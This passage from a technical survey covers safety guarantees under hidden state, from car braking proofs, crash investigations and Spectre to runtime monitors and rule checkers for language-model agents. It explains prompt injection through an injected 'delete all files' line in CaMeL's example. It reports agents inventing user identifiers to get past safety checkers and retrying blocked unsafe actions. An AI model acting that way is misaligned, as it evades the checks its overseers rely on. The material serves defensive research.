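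The best reply is to include the bad case in the proof. If the assumed minimum deceleration under braking is 3 metres per second squared, the car keeps a distance of 67 metres and ice no longer violates the model. The car must also keep this distance on dry roads. Testing the brakes in advance, as Fulton and Platzer's agent might, would allow a shorter distance, but gentle braking may work normally on ice that is too slippery for an emergency stop.

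Wide limits can even cover causes that nobody listed. Mitsch and colleagues let obstacles move in any way up to a maximum speed, so their proof does not depend on why a pedestrian suddenly starts to run. The proof covers any hidden variable whose effects stay within the limits, but it no longer applies if an obstacle exceeds them, such as a cyclist faster than the assumed maximum.

If a variable is missing from every model, a tolerance calculation or a set of candidate models can't reveal it, because both use only the models they are given. A model monitor or a Markov test can show that something is missing once the variable affects the data, but people still have to identify it.

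In the highway simulator's written specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the version Prebet and colleagues received, the command lowered a reference speed by 5 metres per second, and the car then adjusted its speed to match. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a reference speed of 20 would therefore accelerate to 15 when told to brake. The verified model had no variable for the reference speed, which the researchers discovered by examining the software by hand.

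## Evidence from whole-run testing and from systems in use

Engineers can estimate a policy's failure rate without any model by running the policy many times and counting the failures. This requires no Markov assumption because each run is one sample, whatever hidden state affected it. But showing that a rare harm is rare takes a very large number of runs. Accident reports cannot give a failure rate, but they show how hidden state arises in real systems.

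### The 3/n rule

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of all runs. The probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a test without failures, the upper limit for p at 95% confidence is the value that would have made such a clean test only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a policy completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996) rounded up. At that confidence level, 300 runs without a failure support the claim that the policy fails in under 1% of runs, but no lower limit. A limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, a 1% limit takes about 470 runs instead of 300.

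For small n, the exact formula gives a slightly lower limit than 3/n. *REIN* (2026) applies the exact formula to language models, counting correct answers instead of failures. If a model gives no correct answer in 8 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 31.23%. If it gives none in 64 attempts, the limit is 4.57%.

The rule works well for conditions that persist during a run. In the earlier example of a bad mode that lasts for whole runs, a model without the mode gave twice the true average failure probability. With enough runs, the fraction that failed would approach the true average, even if nobody knew the mode existed.

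### What the rule assumes

The test runs must be independent, and later runs must come from the same mix of conditions. Suppose an engineer does ten runs a day for 30 days, and failures happen only in a kind of weather that lasts all day. The test then has 30 independent samples instead of 300, so it supports only the claim that the failure rate is under 10%.

A rare condition, such as darkness in one run in 1,000, may not occur in the test. Even if the policy always fails in the dark, the claim that it fails in under 1% of runs is still right for that mix of runs. The claim is wrong for an operator who works only at night.

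The policy must also stay the same. If it keeps learning, or if the company updates the software, the old runs are evidence about a different policy. Choosing a policy by its test results causes a similar problem. If ten policies each fail in 1% of runs, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them completes 300 runs without a failure. An engineer who picks that one and reports a failure rate "under 1%" has overstated the evidence and needs to test that policy on new runs.

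### Guarantees for learned robot policies

*Memory Without Curation* (2026), which trains robot policies with memory, states these assumptions explicitly. It treats each run as an independent trial that succeeds or fails. In its real-world tests, an operator resets and randomises the scene before every run so that one run does not affect the next. The paper reports a probability distribution for the success rate instead of a single limit, and it starts by treating all rates as equally likely. From that starting point, 300 runs without a failure would also put the failure rate below 1% with 95% probability.

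In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), a learned policy proposes actions to a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model. A theorem covers the combined system in that model, whatever the policy proposes. It does not establish how often the controller will use the proposals, or how the combined system's cost compares with that of the conventional controller alone. The researchers estimate both from test runs, with the policy fixed beforehand and the starting states drawn independently of training and model selection.

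They use Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any measurement between 0 and 1. For rare failures, it gives a much looser bound than the 3/n rule. After 300 clean runs, its upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 7%.

A robot that will face new tasks must be tested on many tasks as well as over many runs. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples tasks, runs the policy several times on each, and bounds the probability that it will perform below a chosen level on a new task from the same source. The bound accounts for the limited number of both tasks and runs per task. If a policy does well on ten tasks, the exact formula still cannot rule out poor performance on up to 26% of new ones, even after a million runs on each task tested.

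Because real runs are expensive, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of them with many simulated ones. The aim is a confidence interval for real performance that holds even though the simulator is imperfect. The real test environments must still be an independent sample of those in which the robot will work.

### Rare harms

For traffic deaths, miles driven take the place of runs. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives a human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving car would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. Showing that the car is safer than human drivers would take longer, because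 it requires distinguishing two very small rates.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating a self-driving car's safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car goes on sale. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and Automotive Fleet quotes Paddock as saying that even 10 million would not be enough. Ten million miles without a death would show only that the death rate is at most 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human benchmark. On a strict reading, the count also restarts with every software update.

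### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

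The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and after each change it predicted her path without using her earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
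| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software discarded the woman's movement across the road. Position and velocity together predict where a person will be in two seconds much better than position alone. The software could have calculated her velocity from positions it had already measured. By ignoring them, it turned something the car had observed into hidden state. In place of her measured movement, it used assumptions based on the label, such as that a bicycle in a traffic lane will travel along it.

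The lost time mattered because the car could have stopped if it had braked earlier. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 44.8 miles per hour and was 74 metres away. At the strongest braking the software allowed, 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 29 metres, plus some distance while the brakes took hold. At 1.2 seconds, when the software first predicted a collision, the car needed about 27 metres to stop and had about 22. The software then delayed braking for one second, which was meant to prevent false alarms, and the car was still travelling at about 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

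Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Uber had made other changes too, so the earlier braking can't be attributed to keeping the history alone.

The discarded history is only part of the explanation. The NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

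### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Its analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, traces the second movement to a chain of errors:

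1. To decide where the impact had occurred, the software used its tracking data from just before the collision.
2. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its lidar, a laser sensor, could pick up only her raised leg. The tracking data placed her beside the car, so the software registered a side impact.
3. After a side impact of this kind, the software had the car pull over to the outermost lane. After a frontal one, it would have made an emergency stop.
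4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognising this.

The hidden variable was the pedestrian's position under the car, though data from other sensors contained evidence of it. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car stopped because a difference in its wheel speeds triggered a fault response. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

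Koopman and Exponent emphasize different errors. Koopman says the car behaved as if it had forgotten a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away, and argues that it should not have moved again without approval from remote staff. Exponent concludes that the gaps in classifying her as a pedestrian did not contribute to the second movement, because the software responds to any collision with a non-vehicle as if it had hit a person. In its account, the car got her position wrong. Both explanations point to the same remedy, which is for the car to record that it has just hit someone and stay put until somebody has found that person. A car that did this would not have dragged her, even without knowing her position.

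Neither the Uber car nor the Cruise car is known to have had a safety proof based on an MDP, so the two collisions show how hidden state arises in use, not that a proof failed. They also show that hidden state can arise without a broken component. The Uber system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, and Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the Cruise collision. A proof that assumed an object's tracked position was its true position would not have covered either situation.

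### Bugs in verified distributed systems

In conventional software, researchers have searched for failures in systems that already had proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to keep their data consistent even when messages get lost or, in some designs, a computer crashes. Its protocol is the set of rules for doing this, and each prototype came with a machine-checked proof that its code follows the protocol.

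The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that a single read from the network returns a complete request, and could crash when it did not |
| Specification | 2 | A check in one of Chapar's example programs could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashed, IronFleet's tools reported that the code had passed |
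| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

One of the Chapar bugs resembles the hidden-state problems in earlier sections. The proof assumed a network that delivers each message once, but the real one could deliver a message twice. Before applying an update, a server checked that all of that update's dependencies had arrived. The correct action also depended on whether the server had already applied the update, which it did not check. An old update that arrived again therefore passed the check and could overwrite newer data.

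Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes, which is a good result for verification because they looked for them specifically during more than eight months of work. They also sampled 555 bug reports from a year of reports on four widely used unverified systems, and counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are far larger and have many more features and users. Three prototypes and 16 bugs are also a small sample, and the search may have missed some bugs.

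The bugs were concentrated in the connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools. These parts typically came to a few hundred lines, so the researchers could build a test kit for them that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. Its developers' *What the Proofs Assume* similarly explains that the assumptions are where faults can still occur, and that a short list of them is much easier to examine than thousands of lines of code.

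### Spectre: state inside the processor

Sometimes the missing variable is in the hardware. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and executing them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Spectre attacks use these traces to steal secret data.

For example, a program may check that a requested position lies inside a list before it reads the entry there. An attacker first makes many valid requests, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed, and then requests a position outside the list that holds part of a password. The processor reads that part before the check finishes and uses it to choose which other data to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the loaded data stay in the cache. The attacker can then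 work out what the processor read by measuring which data load quickly.

Many earlier security proofs assumed that a processor executes instructions strictly in order. In such a model the program never reads the password, so a proof that it leaks nothing can be correct. But the model omits the contents of the cache and the record of past requests that shapes the processor's guesses. In *SoK*, a survey of software defences, Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues write that developers of verification tools now have to reason about such details. Adding these variables to the model is the same repair as adding recent actions to the state when observations arrive late, and it became possible only after researchers had discovered which variables were missing.

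### How far the software cases carry over

The distributed systems suggest that a proof can remove the kind of error it covers, and that the remaining errors occur mostly where the proved part meets the rest of the system. For a learned policy, that boundary includes the camera, the perception network, and the brakes or motors. It is much harder to test than a few hundred lines of code, because nobody can list every image that will cause a perception network to mistake a marking for a centreline, as TaxiNet did. For a network read, by contrast, an engineer can look up the allowed results and write code that handles each one.

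Eleven of 16 bugs were in the connecting code of three prototypes, but that proportion can't be used to estimate what share of a robot's failures comes from its sensors. Spectre also differs from the driving cases, where darkness and shadows occur regardless of the policy's weaknesses. A Spectre attacker looks for the missing variable and exploits it on purpose, so a low average failure rate offers little protection.

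### Missing rates and unrecorded causes

Calculating a failure rate requires counts of both failures and opportunities to fail, and public records often contain only the first. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road-safety regulator's investigation of Cruise, covers 2,759 reports about how the cars behaved around pedestrians and after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, five involved a collision with one, and three of the collisions caused injuries. The document does not include the miles driven. Dividing the five collisions by the 1,113 conflicts would not help much, because the result depends on what Cruise counted as a conflict.

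In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to show by driving alone that they happen less than once in 10 million miles.

Causes can be missing from the record too. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the official form for the same recall, lists the cause of the defect as "NR" (not reported). Exponent's analysis is more informative, but it relied on data from Cruise, and the public version is heavily redacted (Stanford CIS, 2024).

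Even a complete log contains only what the car's sensors and software recorded. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe collision because Uber's system had stored each classification, and they could find the San Francisco pedestrian's legs in the video because a camera was pointed at them. If a car slides on a patch of ice and no sensor measures the road surface, the log will show the slide but not the ice.

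## Probabilistic models and rule-based guarantees for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next step, usually a call to a tool such as a web browser, a database or an email account. Some researchers fit a Markov model to the agent's past behaviour and use it to predict failures. Others enforce rules on the agent's actions without making predictions. Rules are more reliable than Markov models when part of the state is hidden, but they cover only the conditions someone wrote into them.

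### Why these agents strain the Markov assumption

A language model's next step depends on its context, the text it has received and generated so far. The full context, together with the state of the outside world, would have the Markov property. But almost no context occurs twice, so nobody can estimate each context's transition probabilities. A context of only 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible values. A usable probabilistic model has to group many contexts into one state, which can discard information that affects the next step, such as an instruction from early in a long conversation.

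Much of the state also lies outside the context. Some agents store notes that later runs read, and the data in their tools changes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) lists database copies that lag behind the original, requests that time out after the change has gone through, and other users who alter the same record. In each case, the same action taken after the same context can have different results.

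A model's own confidence does little to identify unsafe actions. Zheng and colleagues asked several open models to propose changes to simulated computer infrastructure and state their confidence. For models that never declined to act, 41.7% of the proposals would have been unsafe if carried out directly, though this share depends on the mix of test cases the researchers chose. Stated confidence distinguished safe proposals from unsafe ones about as well as chance.

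### ProbGuard: a Markov chain over chosen conditions

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, reduce the state to a few yes-or-no conditions, called predicates. Their example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has five steps:

1. Run the agent many times and record traces, the sequences of situations it passes through.
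2. Describe each situation with predicates that a human expert has chosen. Here they are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one state.
3. Count the transitions between states and turn the counts into a Markov chain. In the example, the robot goes from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on, in the kitchen" with probability 31/184, or about 0.17. The method adds one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that none gets probability zero merely because it is missing from the traces.
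4. As the agent runs, use PRISM to calculate the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state from the current one.
5. If this probability is below a threshold θ, stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and 30 traces per task.

| Intervention | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
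| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability is below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop if it is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevents most unsafe behaviour but also stops the agent from completing most tasks. Warnings preserve about 80% of completed tasks, with an unsafe rate of 14.1%.

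The second test used the Apollo driving system, which combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model. ProbGuard raised an alarm beforehand in all seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. With θ = 0.3, it raised no alarms on safe drives, and its average warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. Three of the seven averages were under a second, and the shortest was less than the 0.1 seconds one check takes. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came with θ = 0.7, where ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive. A monitor that always raises an alarm would also detect every accident, so the long warnings at that threshold are weak evidence that ProbGuard can predict accidents.

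For household tasks, calculating the probability took an average of 430 milliseconds per decision. The chain does not change during use, so ProbGuard can calculate the result for every state in advance. This reduces the delay to less than 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states.

### What the statistical bound covers

Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough traces, the probability computed from the fitted chain is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they calculate that the household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 traces and the driving chains between 185 and 1,016. They used 30 and acknowledge that the bound therefore does not apply to the chains they tested. A margin of 0.1 is also too wide to check a 1% limit. The required number of traces grows roughly with 1/ε², so a margin of 0.01 would take about 100 times as many.

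Wang and colleagues get the lower figure for driving by leaving out the extra counts from step 3. The car stays in the same state in more than 99.9% of steps, and with those counts the bound would require an impractical number of traces. Without them, a transition absent from the traces gets probability zero. An event that occurs in 9.5% of runs still has a 5% chance of being absent from all 30 traces.

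The theorem assumes that the agent's behaviour follows some unknown Markov chain over the chosen states, and it bounds only the error in estimating that chain. More traces would therefore not correct for a variable missing from those states. Wang and colleagues write that their guarantees "do not cover misspecification caused by an inadequate abstraction", and give delayed effects and dependence on history as examples.

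Suppose the robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on. It always returns in time if it is fetching a parcel, but never if it is carrying groceries. The two errands are equally common, and no predicate records which one the robot is on. With more traces, the estimated probability of staying safe converges to 0.5, although the true probability is 1 for the parcel and 0 for the groceries. Unless someone adds a predicate for the errand, a threshold of 0.9 would interrupt both errands and a threshold of 0.3 would interrupt neither.

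The traces also come from an agent without a monitor. A warning changes the prompt and therefore the policy, so the chain may no longer describe the agent after the first warning. (An earlier section explains why transition estimates can depend on the policy that gathered the data.)

### AgentGuard and the shortage of probabilistic work

Unlike ProbGuard, whose model is fixed before use, *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates an MDP while the agent works. A logging component records each tool call as a transition between states, and Storm regularly recalculates quantities such as the highest probability of success and the lowest expected number of steps. If a value crosses a limit, the system can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

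AgentGuard's example is an agent that repairs software, with states such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". Updating the model helps if the agent's behaviour changes over time, but the developer still has to define the states. If a fifth attempt at a fix is less likely to work than the first, using a single state for all attempts gives an average success probability that is wrong for both. The highest probability of success also assumes that the agent takes the best action in every state, which it may not do. Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept, reports no detection rates, and suggests drawing on POMDPs to define states in future work.

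Few others have tried this approach. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. Only ProbGuard used a probabilistic method, while 13 studies used temporal logic, which describes the permitted order of events. When the researchers repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten eligible papers they had missed. These included AgentGuard, which is also probabilistic, so the count of one is too low, but the field is clearly small.

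Rules can also involve probabilities. For example, a rule against leaking personal data may depend on a detector that sometimes misses such data. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute an upper bound on the probability of a violation that holds however the detectors' errors are related. Suppose data can leak only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 1% of cases. The bound is 0.01, rather than the 0.0001 that independent errors would give, because both detectors may miss the same cases, as with the camera errors in an earlier section. The bound still depends on the 1% miss rate being accurate for the data the agent handles.

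### Rules on tool calls

A typical rule forbids the agent to send a file outside the company without the user's approval. A checker between the agent and its tools tests each call before it runs. Much like the guarantee from the mechanical speed limiter in an earlier section, this one needs no transition probabilities and holds for every policy. But it requires that every call pass through the checker and that the checker's information be correct.

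Such rules can work well on the actions they cover. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, with milliseconds of overhead per rule. Another system, Agent-C, makes the model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. On retail and airline tasks, it raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%.

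Agents may get little useful work done when a checker only blocks their calls. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a checker blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by two open models on customer-service tasks. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They often invented user identifiers to get past the checks. No independent study has reproduced these figures, so they may not apply to stronger models or other tasks.

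The rules also have to express what people meant, because a checker that perfectly enforces a mistranslated rule can still allow the harm the rule was meant to prevent. On one benchmark in the survey, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best model trained for the task got the meaning right in 34.2%.

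Rules that check each call separately can miss harmful combinations. An agent might be allowed to read a confidential file and to post on a public forum, but not to post the file's contents there. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) addresses such cases with a checker that compares each new step with the permissions carried over from earlier ones. The checker therefore needs a memory of the run, as a policy does when the latest observation doesn't reveal the full state.

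### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in data the agent will read, such as an email. CaMeL, a design from 2025, limits what such text can do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe its three parts:

1. A privileged language model receives the user's request and writes a Python program containing the tool calls.
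2. A quarantined language model reads untrusted data and extracts values for the program. It cannot call tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send meeting notes to Bob, whose address appears in the notes. An attacker has added a line telling the agent to delete all files. The program has no step that deletes files, so the line cannot cause a deletion. Injected text might still lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. To prevent this, the policy must forbid sending the notes to an address from an untrusted source, or require the user to confirm the address.

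*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the performance loss modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Dantas and colleagues report that LlamaFirewall, which combines attack detectors with other checks, reduced the attack success rate on the same benchmark to 1.75%. An attacker may find wording that gets past a detector, but cannot use wording to add a tool call to CaMeL's program. CaMeL is awkward for some tasks, such as when a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, because the program cannot list the steps before the email is read.

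CaMeL's guarantee covers hidden instructions but not every hidden fact. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete an unused file, but another program has just started using it. The deletion is part of the trusted program and may satisfy every policy, so CaMeL may allow it.

### The gap between checking and acting

An agent may check that a file is unused, spend several seconds planning, and then delete it. If another program starts using the file in the meantime, the deletion is harmful even though the check was correct. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It resembles the delayed observations in earlier sections, but here it does not help the agent to remember its own actions, because another program caused the change.

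Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025) is the first study of this gap in language-model agents. They examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls and judged that 56 contained a check that could become outdated before the agent acted on it. Nobody attacked the agents, so this count measures exposure. Rewriting the prompts reduced vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. Combining two tool calls into one shortened the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. All the defences together reduced the share of runs containing a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, lists only this study and one on browser agents under the topic.

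*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. In one case, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. Other pages moved a button or let a one-time password expire. All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that selected page elements by their identity often coped with moving buttons, while those that clicked on screen coordinates hit whatever had taken the button's place. Neither design protected against changed prices or expired passwords.

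Jiang and colleagues' defence records changes to the page while the agent plans and cancels the action if there were any. This shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but cannot close it because browsers have no standard way for an agent to freeze a page. The defence also misses changes that have not reached the page, such as a price that has risen on the seller's server but not yet on the screen.

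### Checking at the moment of the change

A database can close the gap by testing a condition and making the change as a single operation. Zheng and colleagues compared several checks on 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting a user new rights. They made another program change the data at the worst moment. Some changes made the planned action unsafe and others were harmless.

| Check | Unsafe changes made | Safe actions blocked | Safe completions |
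|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Block if anything has changed | 0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Block if this record has changed | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Block if the safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

All percentages are shares of all decisions, and safe completions include cases in which the other program had already produced the right result. A separate check gave no protection here because every change arrived just after it. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of actions after a separate check were unsafe, compared with up to 66% without one. Checking immediately before acting therefore removes most of the accidental risk, but an attacker who can time the change could still make it between the check and the action.

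The database must also have a reliable source for the version numbers it compares to detect whether a record has changed. When Zheng and colleagues used the version number that the language model had written into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. The models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had been shown, and it could match the new version by chance. There were no unsafe changes when the surrounding software stored the number.

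An approval can become outdated just as a record can. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that a service verify the approval for the exact action at the moment the action takes effect, and proves properties of this design with a proof checker. In one test, coding agents prepared software for release, and the approval was withdrawn before they published it. A service that checked only the software accepted all 12 releases, while the service that verified the approval accepted none. The check added less than a millisecond on average.

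An agent's behavior after a refusal depends partly on what it is told. In 11 of the 12 protected runs, the agents published to a test site that their instructions named as a fallback and that they had separate permission to use. Zheng and colleagues found that agents retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. When they were given the current data and the exact condition that had failed, they retried after 1.6% of blocks. Clear refusals might therefore reduce the fruitless attempts in the customer-service study, though nobody has tested this there.

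### Conditions missing from the rule

Zheng and colleagues also tested five dangers that their safety conditions did not mention, such as an expired approval or a file that another program had started to use. The check that performed best in the table allowed the harmful action in every trial of all five. The cruder checks, which block an action after any change to the record, stopped three of the five dangers but also block many safe actions. They missed the other two because the relevant facts were stored in a different table from the record.

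The researchers then repaired the rule for deleting files by adding a search for programs that use the file. This worked if a program had finished registering its use of the file before the deletion began. If the two operations overlapped, the database still deleted the file in all 100 trials, because the search used data from before the registration was complete. The unsafe deletions stopped only when both operations had to wait for the same lock.

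Santos-Grueiro's guarantee has the same limit. It explicitly excludes "facts the policy omits" and actions that bypass the protected service. A lock also works only if every program that can change the relevant fact uses it. A database owner can require this of its own programs, but an agent shopping on someone else's website cannot stop the seller from changing a price.

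## The dispute over guarantees in open-ended settings

A setting is open-ended if nobody can list in advance the tasks, objects and actors that will matter. A taxiway is fairly closed, though even its shadows and markings were hard to model. A household robot works in an open-ended setting, as does an assistant that can browse the internet and send email. Sceptics argue that nobody can know that a guarantee about outcomes holds in such settings. Their argument succeeds against the broadest guarantees, such as a promise that an agent will never cause harm, but it is much weaker against guarantees that limit what an agent can do, whatever the world is like.

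### The argument and its target

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A guarantee about outcomes needs a model that contains every variable relevant to safety.
2. In an open-ended setting, nobody can know that the list of variables is complete.
3. Therefore, nobody can know that such a guarantee applies.

The delivery robot from an earlier section shows the danger, because its model left out which way the robot had turned.

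The main target of the argument is guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines by three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves a bound on violations of the specification within the world model. The verifier checks what the AI does, so the AI can remain a network that nobody understands. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, do so by overestimating what can happen. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI therefore accept a version of the first premise.

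Proponents of formal guarantees argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a system's safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Proponents also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

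Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that structural engineers produce estimates, which are much weaker than proofs about the world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance lander, whose engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain software bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

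### Variables that a model can leave out

The first premise is too strong. The mechanical speed limiter and the cap on obstacles' speed in earlier sections both dealt with causes that nobody had listed. Similarly, bridge designers assume a maximum load and add a margin rather than list every lorry that will cross. The premise should therefore require a model either to contain every relevant variable or to limit its effects. This version is harder to dispute and still leaves room for guarantees. However, somebody has to know the limit, and an unlisted cause might exceed it.

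Testing whole runs requires no list of variables, but the results apply only to the mix of conditions tested. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has completed a million miles without a driver's intervention. If other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, those miles are no longer good evidence of safety. The paper recommends assuming that conditions will change, because powerful AI is likely to create new situations.

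### Whether the list can be complete

People can list nearly all the variables in software and chips because they design them, although many security proofs left out the processor's cache until researchers discovered Spectre. The most ambitious proposal for the physical world is Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 work on provably safe systems. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model in Tegmark and Omohundro's approach would be a simplified version of the laws of physics, with a proof that the simplification is sound. Known physics appears to be accurate for everything that current AI systems do, so no unknown force should invalidate the model.

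However, the laws of physics supply only the transition function, not the current state, so the agent still faces an enormous POMDP. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They suggest inferring such facts from data, with cautious allowances for uncertainty.

Dickson considers this one of the hardest parts of the problem. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Google's map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so mapping just the structure of a whole brain at the same resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes. These figures are strong evidence against exact prediction of what a new virus or drug will do to a person. They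 matter less for a proof that a robot can't open a locked door, because that proof doesn't depend on human biology.

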